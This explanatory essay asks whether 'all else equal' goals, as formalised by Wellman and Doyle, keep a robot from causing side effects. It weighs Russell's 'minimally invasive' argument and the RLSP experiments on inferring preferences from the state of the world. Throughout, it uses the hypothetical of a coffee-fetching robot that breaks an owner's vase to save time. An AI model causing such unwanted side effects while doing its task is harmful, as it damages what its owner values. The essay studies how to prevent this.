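# Do goals held "all else equal" discourage side effects?

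## What it means to want something, all else equal

A ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") goal is a condition that an agent prefers to its absence when two outcomes are otherwise identical. For example, "prefer coffee, all else equal" ranks a morning with coffee above an otherwise identical morning without it, but does not compare mornings that differ in any other way. Philosophers developed the idea in the 1960s as part of the logic of preference. Artificial intelligence researchers adopted it in 1991 to give an exact meaning to the goals that planning programs work towards.

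Suppose a robot has the goal of coffee, all else equal, and the fastest route to the coffee machine goes past a vase that the robot will knock over if it hurries. The goal does not favour coffee with a broken vase over no coffee with an intact vase, because those outcomes differ in more than the coffee. The robot might therefore avoid breaking the vase, since only coffee that leaves everything else unchanged clearly counts as an improvement. Or the goal might have no bearing on the vase, so that the robot has no more reason to spare it than to smash it. Or anyone who wants the vase spared might have to measure change and penalise it explicitly. The answer depends on details of the definition, which are there because simpler definitions of a goal failed.

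### Goals as sets of acceptable end states

A planner is a program that searches for a plan, a sequence of actions that leads to a state its designers want. In the classical approach, a goal is a test that every state of the world either passes or fails. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, objected that a pass-or-fail test is too crude to guide action. It gives no basis for choosing among plans that all guarantee a passing state, and no guidance at all when no plan can guarantee one. If a robot's goal is the set of states with coffee in them, a careful route and a route that breaks the vase both succeed, and the test gives no reason to prefer the careful one.

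Wellman and Doyle use the example of the hungry monkey, a stock problem in AI planning. Outcomes in which the monkey has bananas may differ in how long it took to get them, how many there are and how good they are, whether the monkey slips on a peel, or even whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. Many outcomes with bananas are therefore worse for the monkey than many without. Yet someone who judged the monkey by its goal alone would find nothing irrational in a plan that got the bananas but left the monkey far worse off. Designers of planners knew about this problem and dealt with it by adding heuristic evaluation functions, numerical scores that steer the search towards better plans. Wellman and Doyle complained that nobody had said what the scores stood for, so nobody could check whether they were any good.

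### Why coffee cannot simply beat no coffee

An obvious repair is to turn the goal into a preference. The crudest way is to rank every outcome with coffee at least as high as every outcome without it. This sounds wrong even for a single goal, since it ranks having coffee in a burning kitchen at least as high as having no coffee in an undamaged one. With two goals the reading fails completely, as *A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) proved in a theorem labelled "No tradeoffs".

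To see how, give the robot a second goal for a moment, an intact vase, and read both goals in the blunt way. Write ≿ for "is at least as good as", and take the two outcomes that meet one goal each:

- By the coffee goal, (coffee, broken) ≿ (no coffee, intact), because every outcome with coffee is at least as good as every outcome without.
- By the vase goal, (no coffee, intact) ≿ (coffee, broken), because every outcome with the vase intact is at least as good as every outcome with it broken.

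Each outcome is now at least as good as the other, so the two are equally good, though nobody asked for that. The general proof chains such comparisons together to cover any number of logically independent goals. It leaves only three grades of outcome: those that meet every goal, those that meet some but not all, and those that meet none. All outcomes in the middle grade are equally good, so with ten independent goals, an outcome that meets nine is exactly as good as an outcome that meets one.

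The ties also extend to outcomes that differ only in something no goal mentions. Suppose two outcomes both have coffee and a broken vase, but the kitchen is on fire in one of them. Each ties with (no coffee, intact), so they tie with each other, and the robot is committed to being indifferent to the fire.

Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, restated the theorem under the weaker assumption that each goal can hold while another fails. In their example, well-paid jobs are better than badly paid ones, and jobs with short hours are better than jobs with long hours. The blunt reading then makes a well-paid job with long hours exactly as good as a badly paid job with short hours. Someone who prefers the well-paid job with long hours cannot add that preference to her list, because it contradicts what the list already implies. This is a practical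 defect because people state their preferences a piece at a time, and a usable definition has to let them add more.

### Von Wright's holistic preferences

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright had given a better definition nearly thirty years earlier, in *The Logic of Preference* (1963). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), he explained a preference between two states as a preference between changes. Suppose a person prefers coffee to tea. If she has both, she would rather lose the tea than the coffee. If she has only coffee, she would rather keep it than swap, and if she has only tea, she would rather swap. If she has neither, she would rather get only coffee than only tea. In each case, everything apart from the two drinks stays the same.

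Von Wright built this constancy into his logic as a principle called amplification. For any further condition r, preferring coffee to tea means preferring coffee with r to tea with r, and coffee without r to tea without r. In *Everything Else Being Equal*, van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2008) give the example of a person who prefers her raincoat to her umbrella but might still choose the umbrella with her boots over the raincoat without them. This choice is consistent with her preference, because the options also differ in whether she has her boots.

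Von Wright (1972) called such preferences "holistic" in a later paper, *The logic of preference reconsidered*. One state is holistically better than another when the world containing it is preferred in every pair of possible worlds "which differ only in those two states and in no others". He warned that holistic preferences do not put all states in a single ranking from best to worst, and he blamed much of the confusion in earlier work on a failure to notice this. He considered defining a good state as one that is holistically better than its contradictory, which is essentially what AI researchers later meant by a goal. He found this unsatisfying as an account of goodness because it conflicts with deep-rooted intuitions about good and bad, and he thought a better account would compare states with a world that has no value either way.

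In ordinary speech, "coffee is better, other things being equal" can have two meanings, which van Benthem and colleagues distinguish. On the "normal" reading, coffee is better when other things are normal, a rule of thumb that allows an exception or two. On the "equal" reading, coffee must be at least as good in every circumstance, however odd, provided that the circumstance is the same on both sides of the comparison. The definitions below use this second, stricter reading.

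### Wellman and Doyle's definitions

Von Wright's amplification works on written sentences, holding constant every letter that does not appear in the statement of the preference. Doyle and Wellman considered their own definition very close to his, but remarked that he had not dealt with the difficulties of fixing "all else" in this way. Wellman and Doyle's 1991 definitions start instead from outcomes and an explicit choice of the variables that describe them.

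An outcome describes how things turn out, as fully as the agent's model allows. It may be the state at the end of a plan or the whole history along the way, but it has to include everything that the agent cares about and might affect. Wellman and Doyle assume that the agent has a complete and transitive preference order over outcomes. Complete means that for any two outcomes, at least one is as good as the other. One outcome is strictly better than another when it is at least as good and the reverse does not hold. When each is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent between them.

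A framing is the choice of variables in which to describe outcomes. Formally it is a one-to-one map from outcomes to lists of values, so that no two outcomes share a list and no distinction gets lost. Let the first entry in the list record whether there is coffee. Everything after it, which is to say everything the goal does not mention, is the residual, written r. Coffee is then a goal in that framing if

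(coffee, r) ≿ (no coffee, r), for every residual r, wherever both outcomes exist.

Coffee is a goal, all else equal, if having it is at least as good as lacking it whenever the rest of the world is the same in both cases. It is a strict goal if, in addition, lacking coffee is not a goal, which means that having coffee is strictly better for at least one way the rest of the world could turn out.

The residual can make a goal irrelevant but cannot reverse the preference for it. In a burning house, coffee may be no better than no coffee, and it can still be a goal. But suppose the owner has a heart complaint on some mornings, when coffee is worse for her than none. If the framing lists the complaint as a separate variable, coffee is not a goal for her, even if she is better off with it on every other morning. The definition compares two outcomes only if both exist, so it ignores residuals that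 occur only with the condition or only without it. For example, if the model allows wet coffee grounds only where there is coffee, an outcome with grounds has no partner without coffee, and the definition places no requirement on it. Whether a condition counts as a goal can therefore depend on the framing, because the variables determine which outcomes form pairs.

Wellman and Doyle explain that holding the residual fixed avoids the absurd claim that any outcome with coffee beats any outcome without it. It also lets an agent that knows something about its situation compare outcomes within that situation. Applied to the two goals from the theorem, the definition ranks (coffee, intact) highest and (no coffee, broken) lowest, but it does not rank the two mixed outcomes against each other. The owner can later add that she would give up the coffee to keep the vase, or the vase to get the coffee,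 without contradicting herself.

In most planners, a goal expresses both what is desirable and what the program has committed itself to pursue. Wellman and Doyle also deliberately limit their definition to what is desirable, so "prefer coffee, all else equal" doesn't oblige the robot to get coffee. Nor does getting it guarantee an improvement, because coffee may bring bad consequences through its connections with other variables. A plan that delivers the coffee and breaks the vase might leave the owner worse off than no plan at all, even though coffee is still one of her goals.

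### The coffee and the vase

With one goal again and only two variables, there are four possible outcomes: coffee or no coffee, with the vase intact or broken. The robot has three plans, each of which leads with certainty to one outcome. The careful plan gives (coffee, intact), the quick plan gives (coffee, broken), and staying put gives (no coffee, intact). No plan leads to (no coffee, broken), but the ranking still includes it because the definition compares all possible outcomes, including those the robot can't currently bring about. Suppose coffee is strictly better than no coffee, whether the vase is intact or broken.

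Wellman and Doyle also use their definition in reverse, to derive preferences from goals. Given a set of goals, one outcome is at least as good as another when both have the same residual and the first meets every goal that the second meets. The coffee goal ranks two of the six possible pairs of outcomes.

| Pair of outcomes | Ranking from the coffee goal |
|---|---|
| (coffee, intact) and (no coffee, intact) | the first is better |
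| (coffee, broken) and (no coffee, broken) | the first is better |
| (coffee, intact) and (coffee, broken) | unranked |
| (no coffee, intact) and (no coffee, broken) | unranked |
| (coffee, broken) and (no coffee, intact) | unranked |
| (coffee, intact) and (no coffee, broken) | unranked |

The outcomes can be sorted into two boxes, one for worlds with the vase intact and one for worlds with it broken, and outcomes are compared only within a box. Van Benthem and colleagues build their logic on this picture, which they take from Doyle and Wellman. Of the three plans, the careful plan ranks above staying put, and the quick plan is not ranked against either.

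The default outcome is what happens if the agent does nothing, here (no coffee, intact). A side effect is a change in the residual compared with the default outcome. The quick plan has one, the broken vase, and the careful plan has none. The coffee is not a side effect because it belongs to the goal. The default outcome can differ from how things stood when the robot set off. If the cat was going to knock the vase over at noon whatever the robot did, a vase in pieces at noon is not a side effect of fetching coffee. Side effects in this sense can be welcome or unwelcome, but Wellman and Doyle use the term for undesirable properties that a subgoal brings with it.

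Two outcomes are unranked when the stated goals neither make one better than the other nor make them equal, whereas indifference means they are equal. The owner presumably has a view about her vase, and in her own complete order every pair in the table has a ranking or a true tie. The robot knows only the coffee goal, so it has a partial order that leaves some pairs unranked. Wellman and Doyle proved that goals alone never settle how outcomes with different residuals compare.

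Filling every gap with a tie, so that the robot treats two outcomes as equal whenever it has no preference between them, leads to a contradiction. If the careful plan ties with the quick plan, and the quick plan ties with staying put, then by transitivity the careful plan ties with staying put. But the goal makes the careful plan better. Filling in only one of the two ties avoids the contradiction, but then whether the robot protects the vase depends on which tie is chosen. If the quick plan ties with staying put, the careful plan is better than the quick one, so the robot has a reason to protect the vase. If the careful plan ties with the quick plan, the quick plan is better than staying put, so the robot will break the vase rather than go without coffee.

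## The argument that such a goal favours leaving other things alone

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a robot with an order for coffee has good reason to leave the rest of the world as it is. He wants to build machines that serve human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. That raises a practical worry, because a robot that knows so little about its owner's wishes might be unable to do anything useful for her. Russell answers the worry with the example of fetching coffee in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides from 2019. His answer comes down to four premises:

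1. A request for coffee suggests that coffee is worth more to the owner than the robot would otherwise have expected, all else equal.
2. The robot does not know what the other features of the world are worth to her.
3. Those unknown values make no difference as long as the robot leaves the features unchanged, because they count equally on both sides of the comparison and cancel.
4. Leaving things unchanged is usually good, because the world is already roughly what results when people act on their preferences.

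The robot should therefore get the coffee and change nothing else, which in the running example means taking the careful plan.

### What the first three premises prove

Let c be what the coffee is worth to the owner and v what the intact vase is worth to her, and suppose for simplicity that the two values add up. The robot knows neither number. Staying put gives her v, the careful plan gives her c + v, and the quick plan gives her c. The three comparisons are then:

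- The careful plan beats staying put by c.
- The quick plan beats staying put by c − v.
- The careful plan beats the quick plan by v.

The vase's value cancels only when the careful plan is compared with staying put, so the careful plan is better than staying put whatever the vase is worth, provided that c is positive. Premise 1 almost guarantees that it is. A robot that started with no view either way, and then learned that coffee is worth more than it expected, would now expect c to be positive. If the robot had expected coffee to be harmful, c might still not be positive. The ceteris paribus goal in the running example ranks the careful plan above staying put without assuming that the values can be added together.

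The first three premises show that the careful plan is better than doing nothing, but they give no information about v, so they cannot settle the other two comparisons. The robot should spare the vase if the owner is fond of it, but the quick plan is better if she wants to get rid of it. If the robot acts on its average estimate of v, and that estimate is zero, it has no reason to prefer either plan, and saving ten seconds would be enough to make it choose the quick one.

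Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, his book on the control of AI, makes the same distinction. Suppose a human, Harriet, prefers coffee to no coffee, all else equal. If her robot, Robbie, can get coffee without changing anything else, he should get it, even if he has no idea what else she cares about. But Russell adds that the phrase "all other things being equal" allows no other changes. If the coffee costs money, getting it may or may not be a good idea when Robbie doesn't know how Harriet weighs coffee against money. The same is true if getting the coffee means breaking the vase.

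Russell then looks beyond the preference itself to the fact that Harriet made the request. He draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how listeners infer more than a speaker's words literally convey. Harriet would not ask for coffee if she thought there was none nearby or that it was exorbitantly expensive, so Robbie can infer that she believes it is available at a price she is willing to pay. He can therefore buy a cup at a reasonable price, but if the nearest cup is two hundred miles away or costs twenty-two dollars, he should probably report back instead. By the same reasoning, he could infer that she does not expect the errand to result in a broken vase. This is a good reason to take the careful plan, but it depends on what people usually mean by their requests, so a robot that received only the formal goal, with no speaker behind it, would not have that reason.

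### Why the present state might deserve protection

Premise 4 supplies the missing information about v. Russell's slide describes the world as roughly in the "stationary distribution" that results from agents acting on their preferences. The stationary distribution of a random process is the share of time it spends in each state over the long run. A kitchen changes from day to day as cups break and new ones replace them, but its owner keeps returning it to arrangements she likes, so it spends most of its time in those. A robot that arrives on an ordinary day will probably find one of them. If the vase has stood within reach of her elbow for years, she has probably taken some care not to break it, so v is probably positive.

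Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had made a similar remark about a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish sooner. They expected side effects to be "negative on average", because they tend to push the environment away from a status quo that may reflect human preferences. They thought the environment is already fairly good for us, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. They suggested making the robot uncertain about its objective and having it start with this expectation about random changes. They added that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

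An expectation of this kind gives the robot a reason to spare the vase, but other reasons can outweigh it. If the quick plan saves time that the owner values more than the robot's average estimate of v, a robot that weighs the two will break the vase. To protect the vase reliably, the robot would therefore also need some idea of how much its owner cares about it.

Premise 4 is a claim about the world, and it does not follow from the meaning of the goal. Suppose two women each want coffee, all else equal. One has lived with her kitchen for ten years, while the other moved in this morning and found a vase the previous tenant had left. They have the same goal, because each prefers coffee to no coffee whether or not the vase in her kitchen survives. Yet the vase's presence is evidence of what the first woman wants and almost no evidence of what the second wants. Wellman and Doyle's proof that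 goals alone never settle comparisons between different residuals leads to the same conclusion. Any reason the robot has to spare the vase must come from something other than the coffee goal, and Premise 4 would give the same reason to a robot sent to fetch the post.

### "Minimally invasive" robots

Russell turned the argument into a general prediction in two essays from 2022. In *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), he wrote that a robot will generally engage in "minimally invasive" behaviour to avoid changing attributes of the world whose value it does not know. He made the claim in almost the same words in the companion essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The setting in both is an assistance game, a mathematical model in which a robot's job is to get a human what she wants, which she knows and the robot does not. The robot starts with a range of guesses about her preferences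 and revises them as it watches her act. Russell lists minimally invasive behaviour among the basic results for this setting.

As the arithmetic above shows, ignorance of v does not by itself favour sparing the vase over breaking it, though the wording suggests that it does. Russell notes that uncertainty the robot can never resolve averages out, leaving a problem with one definite objective, but that this no longer holds when the robot can learn more. His qualification points to a stronger argument for leaving things alone. Suppose the vase is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the owner, so that its average value is zero. Breaking it now gives 0 for certain. If the robot spares it and later finds out what she thinks, it can keep a vase worth 10 or dispose of one worth −10, which gives 5 on average. The robot should spare the vase because it can still break it later but cannot undo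 the breakage.

This argument does not need premise 4, but it applies only if the change is hard to undo and the robot expects to learn the answer while it still matters. It gives the robot no reason to leave alone a chair that it can push aside and put back. It doesn't depend on the coffee goal either, since any robot that expects to learn more about its owner's wishes has the same reason to keep her options open. A minimally invasive robot may still act. Russell expects even a robot that knows nothing about human preferences to take "empowering" actions, which expand the set of actions available to the human. Unlocking a door for its owner would be one such action, and it would change the residual.

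Both essays cite an experimental paper that Russell did not co-write for the claim about minimally invasive behaviour. That paper relies on premise 4.

### Inferring preferences from a single state

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the idea that when a robot arrives in a place where people have been acting, its state is already optimised for what they want. They think this explains why a policy of avoiding side effects seems sensible in the first place, since action is more likely than inaction to spoil such a state. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), tries to recover the preferences from one snapshot. A person called Alice acts for a while, and the robot sees only the state she leaves behind. It assumes that her preferences are a weighted sum of a few features, such as the number of broken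 vases and whether she is standing on a carpet. It then looks for the weights that best explain what it sees:

1. Start with trial weights, and assume that an Alice with those weights usually picked the better action but chose almost at random when little was at stake.
2. Work out how probable the observed state is under those weights. If θ stands for the weights and s₀ for the observed state, p(s₀ | θ) is the sum of the probabilities of every past that ends in s₀.
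3. Adjust the weights in the direction that makes the observed state more probable, and repeat until the improvement stops.
4. Add the inferred weights to the reward that the designer specified, which is the numerical score for the task itself. A further number, λ, sets how much the task counts against Alice's inferred preferences.

An intact vase can be evidence that Alice cares about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has walked past it twenty times. If she didn't care about it and had a one in ten chance of breaking it each time, the chance of it surviving would be about 12 per cent. If she took care and had a one in a thousand chance of breaking it each time, the chance would be about 98 per cent. The vase is therefore about eight times as likely to be intact if she cares as if she doesn't. But if it stands in a room she never enters, it survives either way, and the robot learns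 nothing from finding it intact.

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares), one of which had an easy and a hard version. In nearly every test, the specified reward left out something that mattered. They compared RLSP with three other methods. One follows only the specified reward. Another penalises any departure from the features of the starting state. The third, relative reachability, penalises changes that make other states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing.

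| Test | Specified reward alone | Penalty for any departure | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to a door | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train running on a track | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to harvest | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train batteries, easy version | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
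| Train batteries, hard version | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the room with the vase, the robot's task is to reach a purple door. Alice had not walked over the vase, so RLSP inferred that she disliked broken vases, and the robot went round it. In the train test, a robot penalised for any departure from the starting state broke the train at once to stop its position from changing. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, because a preference of Alice's about it would not have helped to explain the observed state.

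The tests that only RLSP passed required the robot to change something outside its specified task. The apple test has no specified task. The basket was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. RLSP inferred from this that she wanted apples, so the robot picked more. In the hard battery test, the specified reward covers only the door, but the train will stop unless someone gives it a new battery. With RLSP, the robot used up a battery to keep the train running, while both penalties discouraged this as a side effect.

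These results complicate Russell's fourth premise. On his slide, Russell concludes from the state of the world both that non-interference is usually good and that a robot can infer people's preferences from their surroundings. In the apple and battery tests, the preferences the robot inferred favoured interfering. When leaving things alone was right, as with the two vases and the train, relative reachability did at least as well without inferring anything about Alice. Shah and colleagues themselves doubt whether robots should take on tasks this way, since a robot might perform the task it has inferred instead of the one Alice set.

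RLSP fails when the vase stands far from Alice's path. The robot knows where she started, and no sensible route from there to her goal goes near the vase. The vase's survival is therefore no evidence that she cares about it, so RLSP gives it a weight near zero and the robot tramples it on the way to its own goal. This doesn't happen if the robot does not know where Alice started and treats every starting point as equally likely. She might then have started at the purple door, where the shortest route would have broken the vase, so its survival is again evidence that she cares about it. But the same uncertainty means the robot penalises broken vases less in the original room and in the train test, because it now also considers many pasts in which Alice had no chance to break anything. An object that none of her possible routes went near would still be unprotected.

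The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, her few actions could have served many different goals, so it learns little and its performance declines towards that of the specified reward alone. If it assumes too long a time, it becomes more confident about what not to break, since the vase has apparently survived for longer, but less reliable about what to do. For example, if it assumes Alice took a hundred steps to collect only two apples, it will infer that she didn't want them much.

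The experiments give premise 4 limited support. Shah and colleagues chose Alice's true preferences and designed each world so that the state in which the robot finds it reflects them. They showed that if a state reflects someone's preferences, a robot can recover some of them, given a complete model of how the world works and a hand-written list of the features that might matter. No gridworld can settle whether real kitchens and offices reflect their users' preferences closely enough. The robots also had ordinary rewards that ignored the vase, rather than ceteris paribus goals, and the inferred preferences made up for the omission.

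*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the 2019 method to worlds too large for a computer to check every possible past. This version, Deep RLSP, learns its own features and trains neural networks to run the simulation backwards from the observed state. In tests on simulated bodies in a physics engine, it reproduced some skills from very little information. For instance, a two-legged "cheetah" learned from a single snapshot to balance on its front leg fairly well, although it sometimes fell over.

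Lindner and colleagues also tried a much cruder method, which rewards the robot for keeping the world similar to the state it observed, without simulating the past. This is close to relying on premise 4 alone, and the results were mixed. Given one snapshot of a cheetah running backwards, the crude method scored about 12,400, against 5,700 for Deep RLSP and 13,400 for a policy trained on the true reward. On balancing a pendulum, it scored 6 out of 1,000, against about 300 for Deep RLSP. The crude method also failed in several of the original gridworlds, where Deep RLSP matched the 2019 algorithm once given the hand-written features. Lindner and colleagues wrote that Deep RLSP could help robots avoid side effects, but they concentrated on teaching skills, and only their gridworld tests included a vase. They also found it hard to train good enough models for running the simulation backwards,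 which they thought could be a significant barrier to practical use.

### When the present state is bad or accidental

The state of the world reflects people's time, money and ability as well as their preferences, and a single snapshot does not separate these. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that assumed he liked it that way would preserve the mess. Knowing that Bob has been busy would help, but it would not show how clean he would like the room to be.

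Lindner and colleagues point out that the state of any realistic environment results from many people's actions, each limited by what the others do, whereas their model assumes a single person. If the vase belongs to a flatmate, its position on the shelf may be a compromise that neither flatmate likes.

The inference can also miss things that people value a great deal. Shah and colleagues give the example of atmospheric oxygen, which everyone wants to keep but which exists despite human action. An algorithm that looks for traces of human effort would not infer that anyone cares about it. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor problem for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems. A plain rule against changing things would preserve the oxygen, but it would also preserve Bob's mess.

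A defender of premise 4 can reply that the premise requires only that leaving things alone is usually good. Even Bob's room is probably better as it is than after a random rearrangement, since he may know which pile holds his passport. This reply works for random changes, but a robot's side effects are not random. They are by-products of efficient ways to do its job, and the owner would have wanted some of them, such as the battery in the train. People also tend to send for help when something is wrong, so a cleaning or repair robot will find things in a state their owner dislikes unusually often. Even the order for coffee shows that the owner wants at least one thing changed, and the robot has to judge from other evidence whether the owner wants the vase changed too.

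## The argument that such a goal says nothing about side effects

Russell has to bring in evidence about the owner because the coffee goal, however closely it is read, doesn't determine the value of the vase. In 1991 Doyle and colleagues worked out everything that a set of ceteris paribus goals implies about how outcomes compare. Such goals never imply a ranking between two outcomes that differ in anything the goals don't mention. On this view, wanting coffee "all else equal" gives the robot no reason either to break the vase or to spare it.

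### What a set of goals implies

The result is Theorem 17 of *A Logic of Relative Desire*. It covers goals about separate facts, such as having coffee and having a letter in the post, where each can hold or fail while the other stays as it is. The theorem makes two claims:

- An outcome is at least as good as any outcome that differs from it only by failing some of the goals it meets.
- If neither of two outcomes comes from the other in this way, then some preference order that fits all the goals puts the first on top, and another puts the second on top.

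Failing goals never improves an outcome if nothing else changes, as removing the goals one at a time shows. In the first outcome, there is coffee, the letter is posted and the vase is intact. The second outcome differs only in that the letter is not posted. Because posting the letter is a goal, the second outcome is no better than the first. The third outcome differs from the second only in that there is no coffee. Because coffee is a goal, the third outcome is no better than the second and, by transitivity, no better than the first. The same step works for any number of goals.

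To show that nothing else follows, Doyle and colleagues go through every way in which goals could force a comparison:

1. A goal directly compares two outcomes that differ only in whether they meet it. The theorem's first claim already covers these.
2. Every outcome is at least as good as itself. This is the same claim with no goals failed.
3. Transitivity joins comparisons into chains. But if one outcome fails some goals, and the next fails a few more, then the last differs from the first only by failing all of them. The first claim covers this comparison as well.

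Every link in a chain leaves the residual unchanged, so no chain, however long, leads from an intact vase to a broken one. Any two outcomes that no chain connects can be ranked in either order without contradicting a goal. The printed theorem tests for a connection in only one direction, but it has to test both. Otherwise it would allow a ranking that puts no coffee above coffee when the vase is intact in both cases, which the goal rules out.

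### Two owners with the same goal

Suppose Anna treasures her vase, while Bea wants hers broken. Each ranks all four outcomes.

| Place | Anna | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Best | (coffee, intact) | (coffee, broken) |
| Second | (no coffee, intact) | (no coffee, broken) |
| Third | (coffee, broken) | (coffee, intact) |
| Worst | (no coffee, broken) | (no coffee, intact) |

Both women prefer coffee whether the vase is intact or broken, so coffee is a strict goal for each of them. They disagree about all four pairs that the goal leaves unranked. The quick plan is the worst of the robot's three plans for Anna and the best for Bea. A robot given only the information that its owner wants coffee, all else equal, cannot determine which of them it works for.

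The conclusion also holds for owners less extreme than Anna and Bea. Leaving out ties, six complete rankings fit the coffee goal. Three of them put the careful plan above the quick one, and three put it below. Five of the six put the quick plan above staying put. The exception is the ranking of an owner who values the vase more than the coffee. This count doesn't show how common each kind of owner is, but it gives no support to the idea that the goal favours sparing the vase.

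The goal doesn't encourage welcome side effects any more than it discourages unwelcome ones. Suppose the cat is about to knock over Anna's vase whatever the robot does. The default outcome is then (no coffee, broken), and the goal ranks only (coffee, broken) above it. If the robot fetched the coffee and also caught the vase, the outcome would be (coffee, intact), which is unranked against the default. Anna would be delighted, but the coffee goal gives the robot no reason to catch the vase.

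### From outcomes to plans

Wellman and Doyle reached a matching result for plans. In a predictable world, each plan leads to a single outcome, so their rule for deriving preferences from goals (Definition 4) applies directly to plans. One plan ranks at least as high as another only if it achieves every goal the other achieves and leaves the rest of the world in exactly the same state as the other does.

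Their Proposition 3 applies to an exact framing, one in which every combination of values is a possible outcome, as in the coffee and vase example. It shows that in such a framing, the rule yields exactly the comparisons on which all preference orders that fit the goals agree. Anna and Bea agree that coffee is better when the vase is in the same state in both outcomes, and they agree about nothing else, so no method could derive a preference about the vase from the goal they share.

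A goal ranks a smaller share of outcome pairs as the description of the world grows. With one goal and n other yes-or-no features, it ranks one pair in every 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. If the vase is the only other feature, that is one in three, or two of the six pairs. With ten other features, it is one in 2,047. Wellman and Doyle refer to the "extreme incompleteness" of the ranking and conclude that a planner can't usually justify its behaviour by its goals alone. They had already warned that achieving a goal may leave the agent worse off, and they took the gaps in the ranking as formal proof of "the inadequacy of goals as the sole basis for rational action". A designer who wants a unique choice in every case has to specify more, such as how strongly the owner prefers one goal to another. Wellman and Doyle still thought goals were useful because they narrow a planner's search and make it easy to check when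 to stop.

### Subgoals can be worse than nothing

Planners usually break a goal into parts and work on each part separately. Wellman and Doyle proved in their Proposition 4 that the parts of a goal need not be goals. Doyle and colleagues gave an abstract ranking of four outcomes as a counterexample, and it happens to fit a coffee machine. From best to worst, the owner's ranking is:

1. A cup is under the spout and the machine pours.
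2. There is no cup and the machine stays off.
3. A cup is under the spout but the machine stays off, so she has a cup to put away.
4. There is no cup and the machine pours, so she has coffee on the floor.

Putting out a cup and having the machine pour is a goal, because the owner prefers that combination to every alternative. Neither part is a goal by itself, because putting out a cup makes things worse if the machine stays off, and pouring makes things worse if there is no cup. A planner that treats "make the machine pour" as a separate goal therefore acts on a preference that the owner doesn't have.

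Doyle and colleagues concluded that such a planner either risks choices that conflict with the underlying preferences or adds new assumptions that change them. Doyle and Wellman later wrote that splitting goals up is often useful and that they did not want designers to stop, but that designers should explicitly recognize the risk. So even if a robot's goal of coffee in a cup is properly defined, the words "all else equal" do not discourage side effects while it works on the steps. The words qualify the preference for the whole result, and a step can have bad consequences of its own.

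### Having no ranking is different from being indifferent

A second robot scores 1 for any outcome with coffee and 0 for any outcome without. This scoring expresses the pass-or-fail goal of classical planning as a number. In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) reported that choosing the plan most likely to reach a goal is guaranteed to be the same as choosing the plan with the highest expected utility only if utility has one constant value when the goal holds at the end and a lower constant value when it doesn't. Planners of this kind were standard at the time. Of 67 papers on planning algorithms that they found in the proceedings of three conferences in the 1990s, 55 defined success this way.

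The scoring robot is indifferent to the vase, since the careful plan and the quick plan both score 1. But it prefers the quick plan to staying put, which scores 0, and this is the comparison that matters most to Anna. If the quick plan were 99 per cent likely to deliver the coffee and the careful plan 98 per cent, the robot would always take the quick plan. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) warns that planners with underspecified goals can cause side effects of this kind.

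The robot with the ceteris paribus goal does not rank the outcomes in any of these comparisons. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes the small improvement test, a standard way to tell a missing ranking from a tie. If two options are tied, making one slightly better should make it the preferred option. Neither robot has a preference between the two outcomes without coffee, one with the vase intact and one with it broken. If coffee is added to the outcome with the intact vase, the scoring robot prefers that outcome, so its original options were tied. The ceteris paribus robot still has no ranking, because the outcomes now differ in the coffee as well as the vase, so its original options were not tied.

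Eliaz and Ok (2006) argued in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* that an observer may be able to tell from an agent's choices whether it is indifferent or indecisive.

A robot can easily lose the distinction, however. Wang points out that a single reward function assumes complete preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Anyone who converts a ceteris paribus goal into a score therefore has to compare outcomes that the goal doesn't compare. McGeachie and Doyle (2002), in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, built several such scores from the same stated preferences. In one example, those preferences did not mention one of the seven outcomes. One score put it level with the worst outcomes and another put it level with the best, and both were consistent with the stated preferences.

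Their method also ignores any feature that no stated preference mentions. Given only the coffee goal, it would score 1 for coffee and 0 for no coffee, whatever happened to the vase. That score is consistent with the goal but assumes much more, since it makes the vase worthless and puts coffee above everything else. Wellman and Doyle had made the same complaint about planners that award a fixed number of points for each goal. They said this practice fits their definition of a goal but goes far beyond what people ordinarily mean by one.

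### Whether having no ranking is safer

A defender of ceteris paribus goals can concede all this and still prefer the robot with gaps in its ranking, because it has not decided that coffee matters more than the vase and is easier to correct. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017) describes indifference as information and incomparability as a lack of information, so declaring two things equal is a stronger commitment than leaving them unranked. If Anna later says that she would rather keep her vase, the robot with the ceteris paribus goal can add this to what it knows, while the scoring robot has to give up a view it already holds.

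This advantage makes no difference to the vase unless the robot acts differently when it has no ranking of two plans than when it ranks them equally. If a robot with no ranking and a robot with a tie both toss a coin between the careful and quick plans, each breaks the vase half the time. The defender therefore needs a rule that makes the robot act cautiously when it has no ranking, and the goal does not contain one.

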